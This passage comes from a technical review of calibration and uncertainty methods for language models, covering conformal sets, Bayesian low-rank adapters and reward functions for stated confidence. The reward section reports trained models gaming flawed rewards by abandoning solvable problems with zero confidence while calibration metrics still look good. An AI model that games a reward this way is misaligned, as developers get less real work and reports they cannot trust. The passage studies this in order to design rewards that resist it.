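The single threshold met its coverage target on average but fell far short of it on the hardest questions, consistent with the objection. Adjusting the threshold to the prompt raised coverage in the worst group by about 9 points on GSM8K and 20 on TriviaQA with full sets. Most of this gain came from learning the threshold, since the version without the conformal correction did almost as well. The correction mattered more in a simulation with ten levels of difficulty, where it raised the worst group's coverage from 84.3% to 88.7%, against a target of 90%.

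Even the best method left the hardest GSM8K problems about six points below the target. The theorem does not rule this out, because weightings built from a smooth function of difficulty cannot exactly isolate one of the five groups. Shortening the sets loses some coverage on TriviaQA because it can remove the right answer.

On GSM8K, returning the top-ranked candidate beat the single threshold on every measure. A likely reason is that a fixed cut-off keeps nearly all the candidates for an easy problem and may reject all of them for a hard one, whereas ranking always keeps the best one available. For a user who wants one answer to a mathematics problem, a good verifier was more useful here than a conformal set.

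## The case for averaging over many plausible models

Conformal prediction takes the model's probabilities as they are and builds a guarantee around them, whereas Bayesian methods try to improve the probabilities. Fine-tuning ends with a single setting of the model's parameters, but many other settings would fit the training examples about as well, and they can give different predictions for a new question. Averaging these predictions lowers the confidence where they differ, which is where the training data don't settle the answer.

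The problem is worst when there are few training examples. The small training set of Winogrande, a collection of sentence puzzles, has 640 puzzles. In one, Ian volunteers to eat Dennis's menudo, and the model must work out which of them despised eating intestine. In *Scalable Bayesian Low-Rank Adaptation of Large Language Models*, Samplawski, Cobb and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B on this set by adjusting 3.8 million parameters, or nearly 6,000 per puzzle. The model got 79% of the test puzzles right but had an ECE of 0.20, because it gave almost every answer it chose a probability near 100%.

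### The posterior and the predictive average

Bayes' rule gives each parameter setting θ a weight that depends on the training data D:

P(θ | D) ∝ P(D | θ) × P(θ)

The prior P(θ) describes how plausible the setting was before training. The likelihood P(D | θ) is the probability that a model with those parameters gives to all the right answers in the training set. Their product, rescaled to sum to one, is the posterior. The prediction for a new question x is the average over the posterior, which in practice means an average over N settings drawn from it:

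P(y | x, D) = ∫ P(y | x, θ) P(θ | D) dθ ≈ (1/N) Σ P(y | x, θₙ)

Suppose there are only two possible settings, equally plausible before training. Setting A gives the training answers a joint probability of 0.02 and setting B gives them 0.01, so their posterior weights are 2/3 and 1/3. If A gives an option in a new question a probability of 0.9 and B gives it 0.3, the predictive probability is the weighted average, 0.7.

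The averaged prediction also has a log score that is never worse than the average log score of its members, because the logarithm is concave. If two equally weighted settings assign the right answer probabilities of 0.9 and 0.3, their log scores average −0.65, while the averaged probability of 0.6 scores −0.51. The same guarantee holds for the Brier score. But the average can do worse than its best member, so a developer who knew the best setting would have no reason to average.

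### Two ways to reach 50%

An average of 0.5 can come from models that agree or from models that contradict each other. Entropy helps to tell these apart. It measures how spread out a distribution is, and for a yes-or-no question it runs from 0 bits at certainty to 1 bit at 50/50. The entropy of the averaged prediction splits exactly into two parts:

total entropy = expected entropy + mutual information

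Expected entropy is the average of the individual models' entropies. Mutual information is what remains, and it measures how much the models disagree. Here are two pairs of equally plausible models:

| Probabilities of "yes" | Average | Total entropy | Expected entropy | Mutual information |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 and 0.5 | 0.5 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.00 |
| 0.99 and 0.01 | 0.5 | 1.00 | 0.08 | 0.92 |

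When both models give 0.5, learning which of them is right would not improve the prediction. If they instead give 0.99 and 0.01, a single labelled answer would almost rule out one of them. The user sees 50% in both cases, but the developer can tell from the mutual information whether more training data would help. Bayesian researchers therefore use mutual information to measure epistemic uncertainty and expected entropy to measure aleatoric uncertainty.

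### From billions of parameters to an adapter

Nobody can compute the exact posterior of a large language model, because normalizing it would mean adding up the likelihood over every possible setting of billions of parameters. Even a Gaussian approximation is too large, since the covariance matrix for a model with 7 billion parameters would have 7 billion rows and columns.

LoRA makes the problem much smaller. It keeps each original weight matrix W₀ fixed and adds the product of two thin matrices:

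W = W₀ + BA

If W₀ has 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, it contains 16.8 million numbers. With a rank of 8, B has 8 columns and A has 8 rows, so together they contain only 65,536. B and A together form the adapter, and a Bayesian method can estimate a posterior for the adapter alone.

Yang, Robeyns and colleagues (2023), in *Bayesian Low-rank Adaptation for Large Language Models*, argue that Bayesian methods also have most to offer in fine-tuning, because it often uses a small dataset and tends to undo the calibration from pretraining. Their adapter for Llama-2-7B had about 6 million parameters, but a full covariance matrix for it would still have about 36 trillion entries, so all the methods need further simplifications.

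### Laplace-LoRA

Yang and colleagues' method, Laplace-LoRA, starts from an adapter that a developer has already trained in the usual way. It treats this adapter as the peak of the posterior and measures how quickly the posterior falls away from the peak in each direction. A sharp fall means that the data determine a parameter closely, and a gentle one means that quite different values would have fitted almost as well. The Laplace approximation replaces the posterior with a Gaussian of the same curvature,

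θ ~ N(θ*, (F + λI)⁻¹),

where θ* is the trained adapter, F is the curvature that comes from the data and λ is the precision of the prior.

For a new question, the method calculates how strongly the answer depends on each parameter. For example, if an adapter has one parameter, with a data curvature of 3 and a prior precision of 1, the parameter's variance is 1/4 and its standard deviation is 0.5. On one question, the trained adapter gives an answer log-odds of 3, which is a probability of 0.95. If the log-odds change by 2 for each unit of the parameter, their standard deviation is 1, and averaging over this uncertainty lowers the probability to 0.93. On a second question with the same initial log-odds but a change of 6 per unit, the standard deviation is 3, and averaging lowers the probability to 0.81 because the answer depends much more on a parameter that the data left uncertain.

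To save memory, Yang and colleagues ignore correlations between layers and approximate each layer's curvature by a product of smaller matrices. They choose λ by estimating which value makes the training answers most probable overall. Laplace-LoRA therefore needs no separate validation set, which is useful when labels are scarce.

### Learning the distribution during training

*BLoB* (2024), short for Bayesian low-rank adaptation by backpropagation, learns an approximate posterior during fine-tuning. It gives every entry of A a mean and a standard deviation and leaves B as an ordinary matrix. At each training step, it draws a random A from this distribution and then adjusts the means, the standard deviations and B to increase

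E[ln P(D | θ)] − β × KL(q ‖ P),

where q is the learned distribution, P is the prior and β sets the strength of the penalty. The first term is the log score of the training answers, averaged over adapters drawn from q. The Kullback–Leibler divergence, KL, is a penalty that is zero when q equals the prior and grows as q moves away from it. The objective is therefore an expected log score, the same proper scoring rule as in pretraining, minus a penalty for leaving the prior.

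Without the penalty, the best q would put all its weight on the adapter with the highest log score, which is also the target of ordinary fine-tuning. When β = 1 and the log score is summed over the whole training set, the best q is the closest approximation to the posterior, in KL divergence, that its form allows.

For one parameter with a standard Gaussian prior, the penalty is (μ² + σ² − 1 − ln σ²)/2, where μ and σ are the learned mean and standard deviation. Narrowing σ from 1 to 0.1 around a mean of zero raises the penalty by 1.81, so it is worthwhile only if it improves the total log score of the training answers by more than that. More examples increase the possible improvement but not the penalty, so the distribution narrows as data accumulate.

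Later methods make a smaller part of the adapter random:

- **ScalaBL**, by Samplawski and colleagues, inserts a short list of random numbers between the two matrices, so that W = W₀ + B diag(s) A. With a rank of 8, s has eight entries per layer, each with a learned mean and variance. On Qwen2.5-7B this adds 912 parameters to ordinary LoRA, compared with about 1.6 million for BLoB.
- **DALorRA**, which Zhang, Ren and colleagues (2026) introduce in *Bayesian Sparse Low-Rank Adaptation for Large Language Model Uncertainty Estimation*, uses the fact that BA is a sum of simple components, one for each rank. It switches components on and off at random and learns how often each should be on, which takes 520 extra parameters on Llama-3.1-8B. Switching off a fixed number at random worked less well.
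- **Bayesian-LoRA**, by Lin, Guan and colleagues (2026), borrows from Gaussian processes, which are probability distributions over functions. A sparse Gaussian process summarises such a distribution with a few "inducing" values. Here the inducing values form a small random matrix U for each of A and B, 9 by 9 in the main experiments. Learned projections expand U to the full size of the factor and the method adds noise. A further learned transformation lets U take distributions that are not Gaussian. If the randomness shrinks to zero, the result is ordinary LoRA.

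A deep ensemble is a simpler method, in which a developer trains several adapters from different random starting points and averages their predictions. The adapters can reach solutions that are far apart, whereas a Gaussian describes only the region around one solution. However, each additional adapter requires another training run.

### Results on multiple-choice questions

The usual tests fine-tune a model on short multiple-choice questions and take its confidence from the probabilities it gives the answer letters. The table shows the ECE on Winogrande's small training set and on ARC-Challenge, which has 1,119 school science questions for training. Each model's pair of columns comes from the developers of the new method in the last row: Bayesian-LoRA for Llama-2-7B, ScalaBL for Qwen2.5-7B and DALorRA for Llama-3.1-8B.

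| Method | Llama-2-7B, Winogrande | ARC | Qwen2.5-7B, Winogrande | ARC | Llama-3.1-8B, Winogrande | ARC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single adapter | 0.308 | 0.261 | 0.201 | 0.101 | 0.170 | 0.164 |
| Deep ensemble | – | – | 0.191 | 0.101 | 0.147 | 0.135 |
| Laplace-LoRA | 0.078 | 0.075 | 0.133 | 0.379 | 0.042 | 0.093 |
| BLoB | 0.094 | 0.096 | 0.079 | 0.040 | 0.088 | 0.059 |
| New method | 0.049 | 0.092 | 0.089 | 0.050 | 0.078 | 0.056 |

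Most of the Bayesian methods cut the error by half or more, usually with little change in accuracy. The new methods do not consistently beat BLoB. Lin and colleagues report a reduction in ECE of "up to 84%", from 0.308 to 0.049 on Winogrande. Their method had the lowest ECE on two of six datasets. They also trained with label smoothing, which sets the target for the right answer slightly below 1 and can reduce overconfidence by itself.

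Ensembles barely helped at this size, but on the larger Qwen2.5-32B, Samplawski and colleagues found that an ensemble of three adapters had the lowest ECE on four of six datasets. The larger model also had less miscalibration to correct. On the easier ARC questions, a single adapter already had an ECE of 0.010, and neither BLoB nor ScalaBL improved on it.

Lin and colleagues also tested Bayesian-LoRA on competition mathematics. On Qwen2.5-14B, it lowered the ECE of the written reasoning from 0.122 to 0.058 and raised the accuracy of the final answers from 49.8% to 51.1%. BLoB lowered the ECE to 0.084, but accuracy fell to 47.2%. On a Qwen3 model with 30 billion parameters, Bayesian-LoRA reduced the ECE from 0.090 to 0.063.

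### What averaging costs

Training adds little to the cost, but every sampled adapter needs its own pass through the whole model at inference. Lin and colleagues measured both costs relative to a single LoRA adapter:

| Method | Training time | Inference time |
|---|---|---|
| Laplace-LoRA | 1.12× | 4.4× |
| BLoB, 4 samples | 1.11× | 6.3× |
| Bayesian-LoRA, 4 samples | 1.23× | 2.8× |
| Deep ensemble, 3 adapters | 3× | 3× |

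With ten samples, a more common number, Zhang and colleagues found that inference took about 10 times as long with BLoB as with LoRA, and 6 to 8 times as long with DALorRA. They also found that DALorRA trained faster than ordinary LoRA, which they attribute to its switched-off components. A developer can avoid the extra inference time by using the average adapter instead of averaging the predictions, but this loses the information about where the adapters disagree.

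The evidence on Laplace-LoRA's memory use conflicts. Lin and colleagues measured an increase of under 1%, but Samplawski and colleagues could not run it on a 32-billion-parameter model in 80 gigabytes of memory.

### Bayesian Adaptation Gym

Samplawski, Kaur and colleagues (2026) made a broader comparison in *Bayesian Adaptation Gym*, running nine methods under the same conditions on Qwen3 models with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters and on related models that also take images. The benchmark is more independent than the developers' own tests, but four of its five authors also developed ScalaBL.

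The comparison includes temperature scaling as a simple baseline. It divides a single adapter's logits by one constant, chosen on held-out labelled answers. The table shows the ECE of Qwen3-8B on Winogrande for training sets of different sizes.

| Method | 160 examples | 640 | 2,558 | 10,234 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single adapter | 0.264 | 0.227 | 0.170 | 0.053 |
| Temperature scaling | 0.132 | 0.126 | 0.103 | 0.058 |
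| Ensemble of ten | 0.252 | 0.198 | 0.119 | 0.052 |
| Laplace-LoRA | 0.177 | 0.189 | 0.099 | 0.023 |
| BLoB | 0.126 | 0.108 | 0.066 | 0.035 |
| ScalaBL | 0.152 | 0.125 | 0.041 | 0.023 |

The gap between a single adapter and the Bayesian methods shrinks as the data grow, as the theory predicts. With 160 examples, BLoB's ECE was hardly better than temperature scaling's, but its Brier score, summed over both options, was 0.390 compared with 0.413, and it was slightly more accurate. With 10,234 examples, the Brier scores were almost equal.

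This comparison favours temperature scaling in one respect, because the benchmark's validation set for Winogrande contains 30,164 labelled puzzles, 188 times as many as the smallest training set. A developer with that many labels would normally train on most of them. Temperature scaling fits only one constant, so it needs far fewer labels, but a developer with only 160 would still have to set some aside.

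On several standard datasets, fine-tuning hardly changes accuracy, so a Bayesian method can add little. With Qwen3-8B on OpenBookQA, a set of elementary science questions, the ECE was 0.056 for a single adapter and 0.033 for both BLoB and temperature scaling. Samplawski and colleagues conclude that a developer who only wants a calibrated classifier should probably collect a validation set and use temperature scaling.

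Bayesian methods did better where the base model had little relevant knowledge and few examples to learn from. MathVerse, a set of mathematics questions about diagrams, has 1,465 training examples in this benchmark. A single adapter for the 8-billion-parameter vision model got 51% right with an ECE of 0.44, while ScalaBL got 58% right with an ECE of 0.15. Temperature scaling reduced ECE further, to 0.10, but didn't improve accuracy and had a worse Brier score.

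Laplace-LoRA was severely miscalibrated on ARC-Challenge, with an ECE of 0.43 for the 8-billion-parameter model and 0.46 for the 14-billion-parameter one, compared with 0.08 and 0.06 for single adapters. Its accuracy was about 90%, so most of that error must be underconfidence. But on MathVerse, its ECE of 0.07 was the lowest of any method with the 8-billion-parameter vision model.

BLoB failed differently on the smallest model. Trained on 640 Winogrande puzzles, it had an ECE of 0.016 but an accuracy of 50%, which is chance on a two-choice test. It was well calibrated because it gave both options about the same probability. A single adapter reached 57% accuracy with an ECE of 0.40. BLoB's random noise and its penalty for moving away from the prior may have outweighed the little that this model could learn from 640 examples.

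### Unfamiliar questions

If the Bayesian argument is right, averaging should help most on questions unlike the training data, because plausible adapters should disagree most there. The usual test is to fine-tune a model on OpenBookQA and then give it exam questions from MMLU, which covers many academic subjects. This table shows ECEs for Llama-2-7B from Lin and colleagues, averaged over computer science, engineering, law and health, and for Qwen3-8B from Bayesian Adaptation Gym, averaged over biology, computer science, chemistry, mathematics and physics.

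| Method | Llama-2-7B, OpenBookQA | MMLU | Qwen3-8B, OpenBookQA | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single adapter | 0.098 | 0.355 | 0.056 | 0.218 |
| Temperature scaling | 0.072 | 0.182 | 0.033 | 0.126 |
| Deep ensemble | – | – | 0.057 | 0.192 |
| Laplace-LoRA | 0.035 | 0.172 | 0.071 | 0.114 |
| BLoB | 0.038 | 0.192 | 0.033 | 0.149 |
| Bayesian-LoRA | 0.057 | 0.152 | – | – |
| ScalaBL | – | – | 0.026 | 0.141 |

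Every method was worse on the unfamiliar subjects. The Bayesian methods and temperature scaling all had much lower error than a single adapter, but temperature scaling did about as well as most of the Bayesian methods. Laplace-LoRA had the lowest average error on Qwen3-8B, although it had the highest on the familiar questions. This suggests some of its success came from general underconfidence, which helps when the questions get harder.

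Samplawski and colleagues also tested changes in the form of a question. They trained a 0.6-billion-parameter model to evaluate logical formulas and then gave it the same kind of problem as a circuit diagram drawn in text. Accuracy fell from about 85% to 62%. ECE rose from 0.03 to 0.13 for the single adapter and to 0.08 for BLoB. ScalaBL and the ensemble did no better than the single adapter, so averaging does not reliably detect this kind of change.

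Another experiment added increasing amounts of noise to radiology images. On very noisy images, single adapters remained confident in their wrong answers, while BLoB, ScalaBL and Laplace-LoRA were much less certain. Temperature scaling again did comparably well.

### Choosing which examples to label

Mutual information separates disagreement between models from uncertainty they share, which a single corrected probability cannot do. Samplawski and colleagues tested this with active learning, in which the model's uncertainty guides the choice of training examples. The task was to match a plotted curve to one of four equations. They trained an adapter on ten random labelled examples, then repeatedly labelled the ten candidates with the highest mutual information, added them to the training set and retrained. For methods with a single adapter, they chose the examples with the highest total entropy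 instead.

All the Bayesian methods except Laplace-LoRA achieved better log scores than the single adapters, and ScalaBL did especially well. This is stronger evidence for the Bayesian approach than most of the calibration results, because the uncertainty guided a decision about which examples to use. But the methods also trained differently, and Bayesian training helps with small datasets anyway, so the experiment does not show how much of the gain came from choosing better examples.

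### How much uncertainty the posterior covers

The quality of a posterior depends on its prior and likelihood, and the priors here are mostly chosen for convenience. BLoB and ScalaBL use a standard Gaussian, although nobody has real beliefs about individual numbers in an adapter. ScalaBL also follows BLoB's schedule for the penalty weight β, with a maximum of 0.1, instead of deriving it from Bayes' rule. The learned distribution is therefore a tuned compromise, not the exact posterior for the stated prior. A Bayesian can reply that the prior still usefully restrains an adapter with thousands of parameters per example, and that test results can show whether the compromise is good. BLoB's failure on the smallest model shows that one setting does not suit every case.

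The likelihood assumes that the training labels are right. If they repeat a misconception, more examples will concentrate the posterior on adapters that repeat it, and the average will become more confident in the error. Averaging helps when there is too little data, but it doesn't correct for misleading data. These methods also need labels. A later section covers Bayesian proposals for questions without them.

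The most serious limitation is that the posterior covers only the adapter. In the earlier example, the model gives 365 possible birthdays equal probability. Adapters fine-tuned on science questions would probably all leave that distribution nearly unchanged, so the mutual information would be close to zero and the entropy split would misclassify missing knowledge as chance. The mutual information therefore measures only part of what the model doesn't know, which is the uncertainty about the adapter that remains after fine-tuning.

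Yang and colleagues answer that pretrained models are already reasonably well calibrated, so correcting the adapter matters most. Lin and colleagues' results on predicting the next token of Wikipedia text are consistent with this. A single adapter had an ECE of 0.0148, and Bayesian-LoRA lowered it only to 0.0141. But good calibration in the original model still does not show how much of its uncertainty comes from ignorance and how much from chance.

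Most of the evidence also comes from questions with two to four possible answers. Zhang and colleagues ran one test with free-form answers, on TriviaQA, and used agreement between answers from different sampled adapters as the confidence. DALorRA had an ECE of 0.052 and BLoB had 0.045, and both had an AUROC of 0.82. They did not compare these results with repeated answers from a single adapter. In Bani-Harouni and colleagues' tests of a similar model, ordinary agreement among ten samples had the same AUROC but a higher ECE. The difference in ECE could come from fine-tuning or from the way each team measured agreement, so it is not clear how much averaging over adapters adds.

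The largest models in these experiments have 30 to 32 billion parameters, while Samplawski and colleagues put frontier models at a trillion or more. They argue that ScalaBL could scale that far because the number of parameters it adds to each layer depends on the adapter's rank, not the model's width. Inference would still take a full pass through the model for every sample, and only someone with access to the model's weights could use the method.

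## Does training on a scoring rule deliver what the theory promises?

A strictly proper scoring rule does not by itself make a trained model honest. A serious attempt at the question must earn more reward than a deliberate error, the training algorithm must follow the true gradient of the expected reward, and training must get close to the best policy. Experiments have found cases where each of these conditions fails.

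### When a wrong answer earns more

Used alone, the Brier score rewards deliberate errors. An answer that is certain to be wrong, given with a confidence of 0, gets a perfect score of 0, while an answer with a 70% chance of being right, given with a confidence of 0.7, has an expected score of 0.21.

RLCR avoids this by also rewarding correctness. Tan, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *On the Effectiveness of Reward Functions in Reinforcement Learning for Confidence Calibration*, worked out which other rewards avoid it. They consider any reward that gives f(c) for a right answer and g(c) for a wrong one, where c is the stated confidence, and set three conditions:

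- **Interpretability:** f rises with confidence and g falls.
- **Proper scoring:** the expected reward is highest when c equals p, the probability that the answer is right.
- **Best effort:** the expected reward for an honest answer rises with p.

Proper scoring already implies interpretability, so the new condition is best effort. The expected reward is p f(c) + (1 − p) g(c), and for this to peak at c = p, its slope there must be zero:

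p f′(p) + (1 − p) g′(p) = 0.

An honest answer earns V(p) = p f(p) + (1 − p) g(p) on average. The slope of V is f(p) − g(p) plus the expression that has just been set to zero, so

V′(p) = f(p) − g(p).

Improving the answer therefore increases the expected reward as long as a right answer is rewarded more than a wrong one at the same confidence. Since f rises and g falls, the gap between the two rewards is smallest at zero confidence, so a developer needs to check only that f(0) ≥ g(0). By the full theorem, a smooth reward meets weak versions of all three conditions exactly when f′(c)/(c − 1) and g′(c)/c are the same function, that function is never positive, and f(0) ≥ g(0). If the function is always negative, only the honest confidence is optimal. For the correctness-only reward, the function is zero everywhere, so that reward encourages effort but does not depend on the stated confidence.

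RLCR just passes the check, because f(0) and g(0) are both 0. The Brier score alone fails, because f(0) = −1 and g(0) = 0. Two natural variations on RLCR also fail. Adding the log score to the correctness reward gives f(c) = 1 + ln c, which falls without limit as c approaches 0. Subtracting twice the Brier score instead of once gives f(0) = −1.

Giving up, by writing a wrong answer with a confidence of 0, earns 0 under every one of these rewards. With the log score, an honest attempt earns

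p + p ln p + (1 − p) ln(1 − p),

which is negative when p is below about 0.65. With twice the Brier score, it earns p − 2p(1 − p) = p(2p − 1), which is negative when p is below 0.5.

Expected reward for an honest attempt:

| Chance of being right | RLCR | Correctness minus twice Brier | Correctness plus log | Brier alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.09 | −0.12 | −0.31 | −0.21 |
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.00 | −0.19 | −0.25 |
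| 0.7 | 0.49 | 0.28 | 0.09 | −0.21 |
| 0.9 | 0.81 | 0.72 | 0.57 | −0.09 |

A model trained on either variation can get a higher reward by answering the questions it probably knows and giving up on the rest. This failure is easy to miss because calibration looks excellent and overall accuracy may still rise during training.

### Rewards built from threshold penalties

Tan and colleagues also connect these rewards to Kalai and colleagues' proposal to penalise a wrong answer by t/(1 − t) at a confidence threshold t. Suppose that the model states its confidence c, and the developer scores the answer at every threshold from 0 to 1 instead of just one. At thresholds up to c the answer counts, and at higher ones the model abstains and gets 0. If w(t) is the weight on threshold t, the total rewards are

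f(c) = ∫₀ᶜ w(t) dt for a right answer and g(c) = −∫₀ᶜ w(t) × t/(1 − t) dt for a wrong one.

Tan and colleagues prove that every reward built this way meets their weak conditions. Conversely, every reward that meets those conditions has this form, except that it may add a constant to f and an equal or smaller constant to g. The two lines of work lead to the same set of rewards.

RLCR corresponds to the weights w(t) = 2(1 − t), which emphasise low thresholds. The integrals are then f(c) = 2c − c² = 1 − (1 − c)² for a correct answer and g(c) = −c² for a wrong one. Equal weights give f(c) = c and g(c) = c + ln(1 − c), a reward that Tan and colleagues call the Brier-log hybrid. The hybrid penalises confident errors much more heavily. A wrong answer at 99% confidence receives a reward of −3.6, compared with −0.98 under RLCR.

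### What the models learned to do

Tan and colleagues tested whether models exploit the faulty rewards in practice. They trained Qwen2.5-3B with each reward on mathematics problems and on HotpotQA questions with some of the needed paragraphs removed. The mathematics problems came from two sets, BigMath and the harder DeepMath-103K. The table shows accuracy in percent.

| Reward | BigMath, hard | DeepMath, hard | HotpotQA, nothing missing | One paragraph missing | Both missing |
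|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness-only | 32.3 | 41.9 | 62.7 | 42.5 | 21.0 |
| Brier alone | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Correctness plus log | 27.5 | 0.0 | 20.2 | 6.2 | 2.0 |
| Correctness minus twice Brier | 31.9 | 0.0 | 53.0 | 23.2 | 9.6 |
| Correctness plus rescaled log | 31.4 | 42.6 | 62.7 | 42.0 | 20.9 |
| RLCR | 31.2 | 39.8 | 63.2 | 41.8 | 20.3 |
| Brier-log hybrid | 31.7 | 29.2 | 61.1 | 40.0 | 19.2 |

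On DeepMath, both variations on RLCR reduced accuracy to nearly zero, and not only on the hard problems. By the end of training, models sometimes answered "Unknown" with a confidence of 0. On HotpotQA, subtracting twice the Brier score cut accuracy by 16% when both paragraphs were present and by 54% when both were missing. The log score reduced accuracy more, which is consistent with its higher break-even point.

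The theory does not explain why training did so little harm on BigMath. The model gets only about a third of the hard problems right, so giving up on many of them should have increased its reward. Tan and colleagues leave this open. One possibility is that the model could not reliably distinguish hard mathematics problems from easy ones, so its options were in effect to attempt all of them or none. Attempting all of them would then be better on BigMath, where the model trained with the correctness-only reward got about 68% right, above both break-even points. Attempting none would be better on DeepMath, where it got about 45% right, below both. On HotpotQA, the model could detect which paragraphs were missing, which may have helped it identify the questions it was likely to get wrong.

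Rescaling the log term fixed the problem. The models stated their confidence as a whole number from 0 to 100, which Tan and colleagues converted to a probability between 1/202 and 201/202. They multiplied the log score by 1/ln 202, or about 0.19, so that a right answer at the lowest confidence earns 1 − 1 = 0 instead of about −4.3. A right answer then earns more than a wrong one at every confidence the model can state, and accuracy returned to the level reached with the correctness-only reward.

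In some applications, a developer may want a model to give up when it is unsure. If the reward is correctness minus k times the Brier score, a model that honestly reports its probability p of being correct earns p − kp(1 − p) on average, which is positive only when p exceeds 1 − 1/k. With k set to 4, answering is worthwhile only above 75% confidence. The danger, as the DeepMath result shows, is that the model may stop attempting problems before it has learned to solve them.

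Tan and colleagues suggest instead subtracting the constants f(t) and g(t) from the two parts of an unexploitable reward. This does not reliably put the break-even point at t. Applied to RLCR with t = 0.5, it gives 0.25 − (1 − c)² and 0.25 − c², which is just the Brier score plus a constant. Under that reward, giving up earns more than any uncertain attempt.

### Unexploitable rewards also differ

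The Brier-log hybrid meets all three conditions, but accuracy on DeepMath fell from 53% to 33% on easy problems and from 42% to 29% on hard ones. These drops are a clear exception to Tan and colleagues' description of accuracy as largely similar across the unexploitable rewards.

A likely cause is that the hybrid barely rewards accuracy at low confidence. The gap between the rewards for a right and a wrong answer is f(c) − g(c), which is always 1 for the correctness-only reward, 2c for RLCR and −ln(1 − c) for the hybrid. At a confidence of 0.1, the gaps are 1, 0.2 and 0.11. A model that correctly reports low confidence on hard problems therefore has much less to gain by solving them, although a right answer never earns less than a wrong one.

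Rewards with the same optimum can also differ in whether they lead a model toward overconfidence or underconfidence. If an answer has a 70% chance of being right, overstating the confidence by 0.2 lowers the expected reward by 0.13 under the hybrid, while understating it by 0.2 lowers it by 0.05. Under RLCR, both lower it by 0.04. Tan and colleagues designed a series of rewards, ordered from most tolerant of overconfidence to most tolerant of underconfidence. The trained models mostly followed that order, and the correctness-only reward produced the most overconfident ones. The exception was Qwen3-4B on DeepMath, where many responses had an invalid format. The choice of reward therefore matters even among strictly proper ones, because no model reaches the shared optimum exactly.

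### How GRPO favours extreme forecasts

A flawless reward can still give bad results if the training algorithm distorts it. The standard version of GRPO divides the difference between a response's reward and its group's average by the group's standard deviation:

advantage = (reward − group's average reward) / group's standard deviation

The division keeps updates at a similar scale across questions. *Uncalibrated Reasoning* (Bereket and Leskovec, 2025) shows that the division also makes models overconfident when they forecast partly random events.

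Suppose an event has a 70% chance of happening, and half of the forecasts in a group are 0.7 and half are 0.9. The reward is the log score.

| Outcome | Frequency | Score of 0.7 | Score of 0.9 | Advantage of 0.9, undivided | Advantage of 0.9, divided |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Happens | 70% | −0.36 | −0.11 | +0.13 | +1 |
| Does not happen | 30% | −1.20 | −2.30 | −0.55 | −1 |
| Average | | | | −0.08 | +0.40 |

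Without division by the standard deviation, the forecast of 0.9 has a negative average advantage, so training makes it less probable, as it should. In a group split evenly between two rewards, the standard deviation is half the gap between them, so the division turns every advantage into +1 or −1. The large penalty for a confident miss then counts no more than the small gain for a confident hit. The higher forecast scores better 70% of the time, so training makes it more probable. By the same calculation, training favours 0.99 over 0.9.

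The effect is similar in real groups, which contain more than two values. When most forecasts are above 0.5, the scores are more spread out if the event does not happen, so the division shrinks the penalty for overconfidence more than it shrinks the gain. Bereket and Leskovec estimate that the bias is negligible when the forecasts are spread evenly and grows as they become more extreme, so the error reinforces itself.

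Their first experiment removed every other likely cause. It used 10,000 yes-or-no questions in 20 categories, each with its own probability of "yes", and a minimal model that only learned how often to give each forecast from 0.01 to 0.99 in each category. After GRPO training, the model forecast 0.99 for every category with a true probability above 0.5 and 0.01 for the others. They then trained Qwen3-4B on results from real experiments to predict whether suppressing a particular gene would strongly affect a given pattern of activity in cells.

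| Method | Synthetic ECE | AUROC | Gene experiment ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 0.239 | 0.75 | 0.292 | 0.69 |
| GRPO without the division | 0.002 | 0.82 | 0.036 | 0.72 |
| RLOO | 0.002 | 0.82 | 0.040 | 0.72 |
| PPO | 0.005 | 0.82 | 0.038 | 0.72 |

RLOO and PPO are other reinforcement learning algorithms that do not divide by the group's standard deviation. All four methods were about equally accurate when a forecast above 0.5 counted as a "yes", so a developer who measured only accuracy would not notice the problem. The gene experiment may overstate the harm somewhat, because GRPO's score on validation data began to fall early in training, but Bereket and Leskovec tested a late version to see where training would lead.

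They trained only with the log score, but their calculations show the same bias with the Brier score. The effect on a method such as RLCR is less certain. All the forecasts in each of their groups were scored against the same outcome, whereas a group of RLCR responses can contain both right and wrong answers. When it does, the difference in correctness accounts for much of the spread in rewards. Leaving out the division is an easy precaution, and Tan and colleagues took it in all their experiments.

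### Five proper rules on the same forecasts

In *How Proper Scoring Rules Shape LLM Forecasting*, Turtel, Wilczewski and colleagues (2026) also dropped the division and compared five strictly proper rules under otherwise identical conditions. They trained GPT-OSS-120B, an open-weight OpenAI model, to forecast news events from articles published before a cutoff date. One question was whether India and Russia would announce a working rupee–rouble payment system by mid-January 2026. They used 7,076 questions for training and 965 for testing, and 28.5% of the test events happened.

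Besides the log, Brier and spherical scores, they used two scores from the beta family, which lets a developer choose where in the probability range errors matter most. Beta(2,8) emphasises low probabilities and Beta(8,8) emphasises those near 0.5.

| Training reward | Brier score | Log score | ECE | AUROC | Tokens per forecast |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No further training | 0.186 | −0.559 | 0.110 | 0.725 | 663 |
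| Log | 0.165 | −0.513 | 0.043 | 0.741 | 454 |
| Brier | 0.165 | −0.519 | 0.057 | 0.751 | 1,089 |
| Spherical | 0.168 | −0.527 | 0.054 | 0.735 | 363 |
| Beta(2,8) | 0.168 | −0.522 | 0.045 | 0.737 | 790 |
| Beta(8,8) | 0.173 | −0.554 | 0.095 | 0.737 | 2,692 |

Every rule improved the Brier score and the ECE. For scale, forecasting 28.5% for every event would give a Brier score of 0.204. Beta(8,8) did worst, probably because it scores forecasts of 5% and 15% almost the same, and most of these events were unlikely. Training with it also led to the longest responses, so the five models did not use equal amounts of computation.

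The differences among the other four are too small to rank them, because each row comes from a single training run. Turtel and colleagues repeated the log and Brier conditions three times each, with different random seeds. Both averaged an AUROC of 0.740, so the Brier model's apparent advantage disappeared. The log reward still had a lower average ECE (0.043 versus 0.066), but its worst run (0.063) had a higher ECE than the best Brier run (0.059).

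Brier and log training did still differ in the kind of forecast error they produced. Turtel and colleagues used a statistical model to divide this error into bias (forecasts that are too high or too low overall), noise (variation unrelated to the outcome) and a lack of information about the outcome. Across the three pairs of runs, Brier training produced more informative forecasts, and log training produced less biased and less noisy ones. Averaging reduces noise, so a user who can average several forecasts might prefer the Brier model. In the main experiment, taking the median of five forecasts improved the Brier model's score from 0.165 to 0.161 and the log model's from 0.165 to 0.163.

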